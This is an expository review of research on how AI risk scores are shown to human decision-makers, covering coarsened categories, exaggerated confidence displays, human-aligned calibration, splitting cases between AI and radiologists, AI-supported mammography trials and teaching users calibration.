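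The 4-point advantage has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, and it shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) preregistered a target of 300 participants for *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* but recruited half that many. However, they chose accuracy as the main outcome in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely.

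Results with the other two cutoffs were about the same as with no AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the benefit. With a cutoff of 70%, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets the same "No" as one with a 10% chance, although the specialist should approve the first and refuse the second. Three cutoffs are too few to show that 50% is better than, say, 45% or 60%.

The specialists also estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Most approved applicants they put above 50% and refused those they put below it. That was the right threshold, but their estimates were wrong because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The experiment is therefore evidence that coarsening can correct bad updating, but it doesn't show how coarsening affects people who use the wrong threshold.

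A simple category was especially attractive in this experiment for two reasons. First, the model had access to everything in the application, and the specialists' own judgments added nothing useful to its score. Following the model was therefore always the best policy, and a display could help only by making people follow it more. Second, both errors cost the same, which is unusual in lending. At the five-to-one cost ratio in the scikit-learn example, the threshold would have to be an 83% chance of repayment.

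Even with the best display, the specialists were 8 points less accurate than the model alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong justify coarsening by arguing that legal liability and rules against discrimination often prevent lenders from handing the decision to a model. Where lenders can hand it over, this experiment favours automation.

The specialists decided about 3 seconds (7%) faster per application with the 50% cutoff than with the full probability. But when they could choose, 69 picked the full probability, 45 a category and 35 no AI. Many would have set the cutoff above 50%, perhaps because lenders train them to look for clearly good applicants.

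Specialists also differed in how they responded to each cut. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which cut would suit that person best. They would move 30% of the specialists to the 70% cut and 15% to the 30% cut, and leave the rest at 50%. They predict this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average. But the prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to ten decisions per person under each condition, and they had not yet tested personal cuts on new decisions.

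### A flag for the 1,000 patients

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the errors are not equally bad, and the best threshold is 10%. The AI-only boundary therefore separates the 600 patients scored at 2% from the 300 scored at 20% and the 100 scored at 70%. A designer who follows the rule will flag the two higher-scoring groups. Of these 400 patients, 60 + 70 = 130 are ill, so a flagged patient has a 32.5% chance of being ill.

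| How the doctor decides | Cost with full scores | Cost with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Treats above 10% | 378 | 378 |
| Treats above 25% | 678 | 378 |
| Treats above 50%, taking the flag to mean 32.5% | 678 | 1,278 |
| Treats everyone with a flag | – | 378 |

The doctor with a threshold of 25% benefits just as the loan specialists did. This doctor used to leave the 20% group untreated, but now treats everyone with a flag because 32.5% is above 25%. The cost falls from 678 to 378, although the doctor's threshold is still wrong.

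The doctor with a threshold of 50% used to treat at least the 100 patients scored at 70%. The flag hides which patients those are, and 32.5% is too low for this doctor to treat anyone. All 142 ill patients go untreated, for a total loss of 1,278. The designer put the cut where the theory recommends, but one of the theory's conditions fails badly because all users of this kind stop following the flag.

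It is hard to design a category for this doctor. Flagging only the 70% group would bring the cost back to 678. Also flagging a random 66 of the 300 patients at 20% would lower the average probability among flagged patients to just over 50%, and the cost would fall to 612. But a hospital could hardly justify withholding the flag from the other 234 patients, who have exactly the same score. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory excludes such random rules.

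The danger disappears if the doctor reads the flag as "treat this patient" and simply obeys it. The loss is then 378, whatever threshold the doctor would apply to a probability. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its doctors treat a flag as an instruction or as evidence. The loan specialists took the meaning of a "Yes" into account rather than simply obeying it, since a "Yes" made them more likely to approve when the cutoff was higher.

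If the doctor treats the flag as a recommendation, it can change the consequences they face for an error. If the absence of a flag raises the doctor's threshold for treating, as a recommendation not to treat did in the earlier example, the doctor may ignore worrying signs in an unflagged patient. For users like this, McLaughlin and Spiess's model supports giving a recommendation only in clear cases and showing only the score when the prediction is uncertain.

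### When users have information of their own

The flag also leads to a greater loss when the doctor can learn something by examining the patient. Suppose an examination finds a worrying sign in 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, whatever their score. In the 20% group, the risk is then 36% for patients with the sign and 4% for those without it, as in the earlier example, so a doctor who sees the full scores and uses the right threshold again has a loss of 288.

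If the doctor sees only the flag, they can't tell a patient scored at 70% from one scored at 20%. Among flagged patients without the sign, 13 of 175 are ill, or 7.4%, so the doctor leaves them all untreated. Seven of those 13 come from the 70% group, and the doctor would have treated them after seeing the score. Showing only the flag raises the total cost from 288 to 333.

The flag helps the sluggish doctor only when the doctor has no other information. With the examination and the full scores, a doctor with a 25% threshold makes exactly the same decisions as one with a 10% threshold, so the flag raises the sluggish doctor's loss from 288 to 333 too.

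Evidence from fact-checking also supports showing the full probability when users have useful information of their own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 2,000 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet, while the model, GPT-4o, had no internet access. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.

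| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 68.9% |
| One of three categories | 72.5% |
| Full probability | 72.3% |

Participants did equally well with either display, and clearly better than with no prediction. The researchers had expected this from an earlier stage with 1,501 other people, in which they measured how often participants were right at each probability shown. Accuracy was lowest, at about 62%, when the probability shown was near 50%, and rose towards both ends of the scale. With a curve like this, merging very different scores lowers accuracy. For example, if a designer merged equally common scores of 24% and 81%, participants would see 52.5% and be right about 63% of the time, compared with about 76% if they saw the two scores separately.

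Merging similar scores did little harm because the curve of accuracy against score was close to three straight line segments. Along a straight line, the accuracy at the average score equals the average of the accuracies at the individual scores. Three categories, one for each segment, could therefore replace the full probability with almost no loss of accuracy.

To avoid effects of wording, Agarwal and colleagues showed users the average probability in each category (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour or a verdict. Their method assumes that a user's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on which scores it represents. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the user and the model rely on the same evidence, as in their loan experiment.

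The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, the fact-checkers were right 62% of the time, so they must have known or found out something its prediction didn't reflect. The loan specialists had nothing to add to the model's predictions, and in that case the right goal is to make people agree with the model. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which display would be best if that were the only goal, and their data favoured two categories, divided at about 52%. In both experiments, then, a cut near 50% is a good way to get people to follow the model, but the fact-checkers often had good reason not to.

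A designer could show the probability and a category together, which neither experiment tried. In *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, Graeber, Roth and Sammon study how investors react to company earnings, which the news usually reports both as a figure and as beating or missing expectations. They argue that when a decision is harder, people rely more on the category and distinguish less between figures within it. If users of risk scores do the same, adding a flag might push a sluggish doctor to treat at 20%, but might also make a well-informed doctor pay less attention to the difference between 20% and 70%.

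### Making the model look more confident

Another way to make people follow a model is to exaggerate its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then revise. The average answer of earlier participants stood in for a model's advice.

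In the first round, people changed their answer only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the alteration of the advice that would most improve the simulated users' answers. With A as the log-odds of the original advice, the altered advice had log-odds of

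sign(A) × (α|A| + β)

Here α controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises, and β sets a minimum for it. When α and β are both 1, advice of 60% is shown as 80%, and advice of 40% is shown as 20%. The recommended answer never changes. The best β was large, so even uncertain advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, the altered advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then gave British participants advice altered in the same way on two of the tasks. Final accuracy was higher than with unaltered advice, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The overall gain across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

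The advice was much more accurate than participants were on their own (about 90% versus 64% on paintings), so almost anything that made people follow it would have helped. In simulations, the gain from exaggeration fell from 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time to 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. The researchers did not test experts.

Exaggerating the probability shown can do harm when users have good evidence of their own. Suppose false positives and false negatives are equally bad, so the user should act only above 50%. The model's probability is 60%, and the user has independent evidence that halves the odds. The correct probability is then 43%, so the user should not act. If the display shows 80% instead, a user who combines the evidence correctly will get 67% and act.

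This kind of exaggeration is also built around a threshold of 50%, because it pushes every score away from 50%. With α and β equal to 1, the 1,000 patients' scores of 2%, 20% and 70% become about 0.7%, 8% and 86%. A doctor who uses the correct threshold of 10% then leaves the 20% group untreated, and the total loss rises from 378 to 678. A designer would have to push scores away from 10% instead, so that 20% looked higher.

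The most obvious objection to showing an exaggerated probability is that it's false. It also works only if users believe it. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. Coarsening avoids this problem, since "above 50%" is true of every case in the category. Rescaling by the error costs can also be honest, provided that the display labels the number as a score rather than a probability and marks 50 as the threshold for acting.

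The benefit of showing an adjusted score can disappear if users learn how often the outcome occurs at each displayed number. They can then work out the original score, so a 60% displayed as 80% gives them no more information than the 60% would have. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a designer who assumes users will always take the altered number at face value may overestimate the gain. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study had no chance to learn the pattern, because they answered only 32 questions and received no feedback on individual answers. A doctor who used such a system for years might notice the adjustment, and might then distrust the model even when its advice was good.

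### When a higher score should carry less weight

Calibrated scores can be hard to use even for someone with no bias towards their own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, start from a rule most people would find sensible. A doctor who would treat a patient at a given level of suspicion and a given score should also treat when either is higher and everything else is the same. They prove that in some cases every policy that follows this rule is worse than the best possible policy, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the doctor's suspicion is a good guide on average.

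The next table gives an example with 200 patients, in which missing a case and treating needlessly are equally bad.

| Score | Ill when the doctor isn't worried | Ill when the doctor is worried |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 40% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The scores are calibrated, since 20 of the 100 patients in the first row are ill and 40 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 48% of the patients who worry the doctor are ill, compared with 12% of the others. But how much it adds depends on the score. When the score is 20%, the doctor may be worried by something in the patient's history that isn't in the model's data. When it is 40%, the same harmless shadow on the X-ray may raise the score and worry the doctor, so the worry adds nothing.

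The best policy is to treat only the 20 patients who worry the doctor and have the *lower* score, which leads to 48 errors. A doctor who follows the sensible rule can't treat only those patients. The doctor must also treat the worrying patients with the higher score, which leads to 64 errors. Under that rule, the best option is to treat nobody, which leads to 60 errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory rules out such cases by assuming that the correct probability always rises with both the score and the user's own impression.

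Someone who had seen the table could follow the best policy, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that people are unlikely to discover such an odd policy for themselves. They therefore propose that scores should be *human-aligned*, meaning that if one case has at least as high a score as another, and the user is at least as confident about it, the outcome should be at least as likely. The formal definition allows violations of up to α, and allows a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence to be ignored. If α is zero, at least one policy that obeys the sensible rule is the best possible.

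For larger α, they prove that the best sensible policy loses at most

α × (c_FN + 1.5 × c_FP)

per case. This guarantee is loose. In the example of the 1,000 patients, with error costs of 9 and 1, even an α of 1% allows a loss of 105, compared with a total cost of 378 when a doctor uses the scores perfectly.

A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The doctor first tells the system whether they are worried. In the table, the system would then replace the original 20% with 5% or 80%, depending on the answer, and show 40% for everyone in the second row. The doctor could simply treat everyone above 50% and make 48 errors, the minimum possible.

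This requires the doctor to give an honest opinion before seeing the score, which takes time. It can also lead to a new form of dependence neglect. The new scores already include the doctor's worry, so a worried doctor who sees 40% and adjusts it upwards counts that worry twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed data from four tasks that people did with a classifier's help. People tended to make better decisions on tasks where the classifier was better aligned with their confidence. But four tasks can differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

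A 2025 experiment tested the idea more directly by having 703 people play an online card game with help from an AI. The experimenters controlled how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own. Players tended to do better when the alignment was better, and recalibrating the AI for each level of the players' confidence improved both alignment and results. The experimenters could control how the players' evidence related to the AI's because they had designed the game, but a hospital would have to estimate that relationship from past cases in which it had recorded the doctors' opinions before showing them the score.

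## Which decisions to leave to the user

Designers can also let a model decide some cases and leave the others to a person, who may or may not see the score. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the most accurate division gave about half the cases to the AI alone and most of the rest to radiologists who did not see its predictions. Breast screening programmes have also begun to divide cases by score, but in the main Swedish trial a radiologist still read every image.

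### Three ways to decide a case

For each score, the designer has three options: the model alone, the person alone, or the person with the model. Agarwal and colleagues choose whichever has the lowest value of

m × V + C

Here V is the expected loss from wrong decisions at that score, measured in missed cases, m is the cost of a missed case in dollars, and C is the cost of the person's time, which is zero when the model decides alone.

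The next table uses the same 1,000 patients and the examination that finds a worrying sign in 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones. It shows the weighted total of errors, counting a needless treatment as 1 and a missed case as 9. A doctor working without the score treats everyone who has the sign. The doctor in the last column does the same when there is no score, but when there is one, treats only patients whose risk is above 50%.

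| Score | Patients | Model alone | Doctor alone | Ideal doctor with the score | Doctor who requires 50%, with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 108 | 246 | 108 | 108 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 150 | 150 | 540 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 75 | 30 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 378 | 471 | 288 | 723 |

In every row, the ideal doctor with the score does at least as well as either the model or the doctor alone. Because an ideal user can ignore unhelpful information, a designer has no reason to hide the score unless reading it takes extra time.

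Even the ideal doctor's time may not be worth paying for. The examination improves decisions only in the 20% group, where it lowers the total cost from 240 to 150, a saving of 0.3 per patient. If each examination takes $10 of the doctor's time, it is worthwhile only if a needless treatment costs more than about $33, and a missed case therefore more than $300. Decisions about the other 700 patients can be left to the model, whatever the doctor's time costs.

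The doctor who requires 50% treats nobody in the 20% group after seeing the score, because even patients with the sign have a risk of only 36%. For this doctor, the best design lets the model decide the 2% and 70% groups and hides the score for the 20% group, so the doctor never applies the 50% threshold to a score. The total is then 108 + 150 + 30 = 288, the same as for the ideal doctor.

### Radiologists next to the AI

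Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to one condition, airspace opacity. They estimated V directly from the decisions radiologists made in their experiment, so the result does not depend on the disputed estimates of how much weight radiologists gave the AI. They set C at $10 per patient, about what they had paid.

If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases alone. Above $100, the best division of cases depends on how well radiologists use the AI's predictions. If they updated on the predictions correctly, the share of cases going to a radiologist with the AI would rise steeply as the cost of a missed case increased. Even at $10,000 per missed case, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those. Given how radiologists actually use the predictions, they should take part in at most 51% of cases, however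 much a missed case costs, and in most of those they should work without the AI.

Radiologists with AI help were seldom the best option. When the AI predicted a low probability, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In the uncertain cases where AI help made radiologists less accurate, unassisted radiologists did best.

Unassisted radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors as harmful as 12.4 missed cases per 100 patients. The most accurate division of cases reduces that harm and saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

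The saving may be smaller in practice. A radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many conditions, so automating the decision about one of them saves little time if the radiologist still has to look at the image. Radiologists might also behave differently once they realised they were getting only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues leave both problems to later research. A more accurate AI would probably decide more cases alone.

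An older meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate current language models, and an average over whole tasks can't show which individual cases a person should decide.

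*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a newer review that covers only medicine, found that AI helped doctors detect more in mammography and colonoscopy. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis it includes, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez chose the studies without a second reviewer and did not pool them, so the review has no new average to compare with the old one. The two reviews' findings are compatible, since a doctor with AI can do better than one without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

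### One reader or two

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an arrangement that needs fewer readings, with 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, an AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

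Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which implies that about one examination in eight still had two readers. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The trial's final results, published in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

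| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance.

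The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the additional cancers found at screening. These would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the interval cancers had not changed. Some of these cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also doesn't show whether the routing or the marks on the images produced the improvement, because it introduced both together. Every radiologist in the AI group worked with the AI, an arrangement that was rarely best in Agarwal and colleagues' analysis. The marks may have helped because, unlike a bare probability, they point to something the radiologist can check.

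A Spanish trial let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and that the programme found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others. A programme that considers its usual recalls worthwhile should therefore not automatically count the increase as a failure.

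Trials that use AI in different ways are hard to combine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, compares MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two readers and a Korean study in which AI helped a single reader. It gives a pooled increase in detection of 13% but advises against using the figure, because the studies asked different questions. England is now running a much larger trial, EDITH, a three-year programme involving nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment had begun by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

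### Where the routing cutoff comes from

In the delegation problem, the cutoff depends on whether the errors a reader would prevent justify the reader's time. Screening researchers often start from the workload instead. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI, includes a simulation in which the researchers chose a cutoff that would exclude about half of all examinations from reading. Such a target implies a judgment about how much reading time is worth spending to avoid a missed cancer, but nobody has to state or defend that judgment.

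Suppose having radiologists read one fewer examination saves $10, and 1 in 2,000 of the examinations nearest the cutoff contains a cancer that a radiologist would find. A programme that leaves those examinations unread is valuing the loss from a missed cancer at no more than $20,000. If that is too low, it should move the cutoff so that radiologists read more examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past examinations, which estimated that triage could save about 70% of human reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

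A fixed cutoff can also select different cases when the model is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The old version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new version gave that score to 93.5%. A clinic that updated the software and kept the MASAI rule would change which women get a second reader. Both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, would still not get a second reader under either version.

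Moving a model to a new place can cause the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that they had to reset the threshold. An error in a routing cutoff can be harder to notice than an error in advice, because no radiologist looks at the cases the model clears.

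### Advice only when it is worth giving

A system can instead leave every decision to the user and comment on only some. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, study experts who decide first and may then receive advice. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert, but contradictory advice takes up the expert's time even if they reject it. Their system therefore uses the expert's confidence and its own to estimate how likely the expert is to accept each piece of advice.

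Suppose the expert has judged a patient healthy, the model's calibrated score is p, and the expert will accept contrary advice with probability a, whether or not the patient is ill. Considering the advice costs α. On average, giving it saves

a × [p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP] − α

so the system should advise treatment only if

p > t* + α / [a × (c_FN + c_FP)]

The less often an expert accepts advice to treat, the higher the system's threshold for giving it should be. When a missed case is 3 times as bad as a false positive, t* is 25%. If α is 0.2 and the expert accepts half of all advice to treat, the system should advise treatment above 35%. If the expert accepts only a fifth of it, the threshold should be 50%.

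Wolczynski and colleagues tested the 3-to-1 ratio on heart disease data with a simulated expert, setting α to zero. The expert recognised the disease in only 60% of younger patients who had it, and was right about everyone else 95% of the time. The expert also accepted advice that a patient was ill more readily than advice that a patient was healthy. They used a conventional advisor for comparison, which also accounted for error costs but commented on every case and ignored the expert's habits. The table shows cost reductions per patient, with a false positive counted as 1.

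| | Selective advisor | Conventional advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's missed cases corrected | 70% | 26% |
| Cost reduction from patients with the disease | 0.218 | 0.081 |
| Cost reduction from patients without it | −0.094 | −0.079 |
| Total cost reduction | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| Change in the number of errors | +18% | +41% |

With the selective advisor, the expert made more mistakes but did less total harm, because the advisor replaced missed cases with less harmful false positives. A hospital that judged the advisor by accuracy would therefore reject it. The advisor was right in only 35% of the cases where it contradicted the expert. That would be too low if both errors were equally harmful, but here advice to treat is worth following whenever it is right more than 25% of the time.

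Both advisors contradicted the expert in about 28% of cases, so the benefit came from choosing better cases rather than from objecting less often. The bigger doubt is whether real experts would behave like the simulated one, which accepted advice at a rate set by a formula. A doctor who found that two-thirds of the system's objections were wrong might stop listening. A real doctor may also take silence as a sign that the model's prediction matches their own, whereas the simulated expert inferred nothing from it. In a further test, the system helped less as its estimates of the expert's behaviour became less accurate.

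### Letting a language model apply the threshold

If people apply thresholds badly, a language model might apply them instead. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, the kind an organisation might run on its own computers. They turned cases from 20 datasets into short descriptions, including one of a student at risk of dropping out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help before a dropout, so the model should recommend support if the probability of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

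The method separates two mistakes that an analyst would also look for in a doctor. The researchers first asked each model for the probability of the outcome, without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and the error costs, and asked for both a probability and an action. If the probability changed by more than the model's usual random variation, the stakes distorted its estimate. If the action didn't follow from the probability in the same answer, the model misapplied the costs.

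Both mistakes were common. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with half for a coin toss. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradiction rate to between 5% and 8% for the three strongest models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the other three.

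The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action it implied. After training with step-by-step reasoning, the three strongest models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the wording was familiar. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less so to new ways of describing the payoffs. For example, a model trained on the costs of intervening might fail when the same decision appeared as a bet. Three of the trained models did worse on entirely unfamiliar kinds of description than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training.

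In another test, the researchers replaced one or both error costs with irrelevant text. The threshold depends on both costs, so a model missing either should decline to decide. When answering directly, untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but the trained models made worse decisions than specialists trained only on complete cases. When one trained model checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to a specialist, the combined system gave a fully correct answer 88 to 99% of the time for five of the six models.

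The study tests consistency rather than accuracy. A model that wrongly put every student's risk at 5% and then always withheld support would pass the test. The results also don't apply to the strongest current models. Yamin and colleagues describe those models as imperfect but fairly coherent, based on earlier evaluations.

When a calibrated score and both costs are available as numbers, there is little reason to use a language model, because a single line of code can consistently compare the score with t*. A language model is more useful when the costs are described in prose or when someone has forgotten to state one. It could extract the costs, ask the user for any that are missing, and leave the comparison to ordinary software.

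### Information, blame and the law

When a model or a program makes the decision, it can't use what only the user knows. For the Colorado caseworkers, that included the current allegation, whereas the loan specialists had nothing useful to add. To find out whether users have something to add, a designer can test whether their unaided decisions are better than the model's at each score.

Automation is easiest to defend when the task is narrow and all the evidence is in the image. In a trial described by Sánchez, an AI screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It correctly identified 87.2% of the patients with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator.

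Institutions may still refuse a system that helps patients, because they answer for its mistakes. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an invented example of a clinic that uses AI to help find cancer. The AI raises sensitivity from 72.5% to 80% and specificity from 77.5% to 80%, which increases the average benefit per patient from 0.18 to 0.40. But in 1% of cases, the clinician misses a cancer that they would have found without the AI. Reviews uncover 80% of these misses, and each one uncovered reduces the clinic's benefit by an additional 30 through blame and legal trouble. The clinic gets almost no credit for cancers found only with the AI's help, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. The clinic's own benefit therefore falls to 0.15, so it is better off without the AI.

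The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that an institution may not decide what to automate on accuracy alone. If the clinic is blamed for AI-related errors more than their harm warrants, it will use less automation than its patients would want. Keeping a radiologist involved in every case may protect the clinic without improving the decisions.

The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

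The Act does not generally require a person to decide each case, so cases can be divided between people and a model. But an organisation might find it simplest to have an employee approve every output, which would put all cases in the person-with-model arrangement, whether or not it suits them. The Act also contains a specific warning about relying on a system too much, whereas the radiologists' mistake with the strongest support was counting the same evidence twice. An overseer could do more good by regularly sending a random sample of the automated cases to doctors who don't see the score, and checking whether the model misses more than it used to.

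## Whether users can be taught to do better

Designers can also try to train users instead of working around their mistakes, but what to teach depends on the mistake. In the 1,000-patient example, the doctor who takes a score of 20% to mean 8% needs to judge probabilities better. A doctor who overrules the model in the wrong cases needs to learn when their own judgment is better than the model's. The doctor who treats only patients who score above 50% may do both well, but needs a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. The evidence is strongest for teaching people to judge probabilities and weakest for teaching them to apply thresholds.

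### Why experience teaches so little

Good decisions often look bad afterwards. For example, a doctor may make the correct decision to treat every patient with a 20% predicted risk of disease, and most of them will turn out to be healthy. If the doctor is trying to be right as often as possible, this will seem like a reason to raise the threshold.

Users may not notice a serious mistake if it rarely causes harm. In the earlier pneumonia example, where the optimal threshold is 1%, suppose a doctor leaves 50 patients untreated, each with a 2% risk. There is a 36% chance that none of them had pneumonia, in which case the doctor will have avoided 50 needless treatments and will have no reason to suspect a mistake.

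Users never discover other mistakes because of the selective labels problem. Lenders see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so experience can more easily correct lenders who are too lenient than those who are too strict.

Even quick and complete feedback doesn't guarantee good learning. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, people rotated a line to separate two categories of ellipses and got feedback on each of 600 trials. They learned a suboptimal criterion even though both kinds of error counted equally. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found that feedback reduced people's bias but didn't change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the stimuli apart.

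### Teaching people how often they are right

Calibration is also hard to teach. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier attempts, in which neither telling people the outcome after each judgment nor scoring them with a proper scoring rule improved their calibration. Most training programmes have combined expert instruction with personal feedback, often over several sessions. Personal feedback is also slow to prepare, because estimating one person's miscalibration often requires 100 or more judgments.

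*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three shorter exercises on 241 people who guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. One group had to explain why each answer might be wrong, and another could bet on their answers. A third group first did 20 practice questions, learning after each one whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a summary. All three groups answered more accurately than a control group. Only the explanations and the practice session improved calibration, and people found the explanations tiring.

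The researchers then tested another 117 people, giving about half of them the practice session before everyone worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Trained participants were right 78% of the time before they saw its advice. They also made fewer mistakes than untrained participants when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers were no more accurate than those of untrained participants. The session seems to have made them better at the task without teaching them when to trust the AI. Part of the improvement may have come from practice alone, since the control group didn't get the 20 extra questions with answers.

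Trained participants more often followed whichever was more confident, the AI or themselves. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

### Learning from a conservative display

Hegeman and colleagues tried an easier approach, letting people see a model's probabilities. They recruited 300 novices online to judge the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants studied 40 examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw a model's prediction after each judgment instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or the model. The accuracy of their probabilities in this last phase determined their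 chance of winning a $4 bonus.

The model was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. A third of them saw its original probabilities. Because the model was trained on probabilities from skilled human annotators, its own were about as uncertain as a person's, which was too uncertain for a model that accurate. Another third saw the same probabilities after recalibration, which moved more than 80% of them to either 10% or below or 90% or above. The rest saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

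| Display | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, conservative probability | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probability | 0.062 | No clear change | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Category only | 0.067 | No clear change | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so an error of 0.063 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, and 0.041 to about 20. Only the people who saw the conservative probabilities became better calibrated, even though only that display misrepresented the model's accuracy. The small gains in accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

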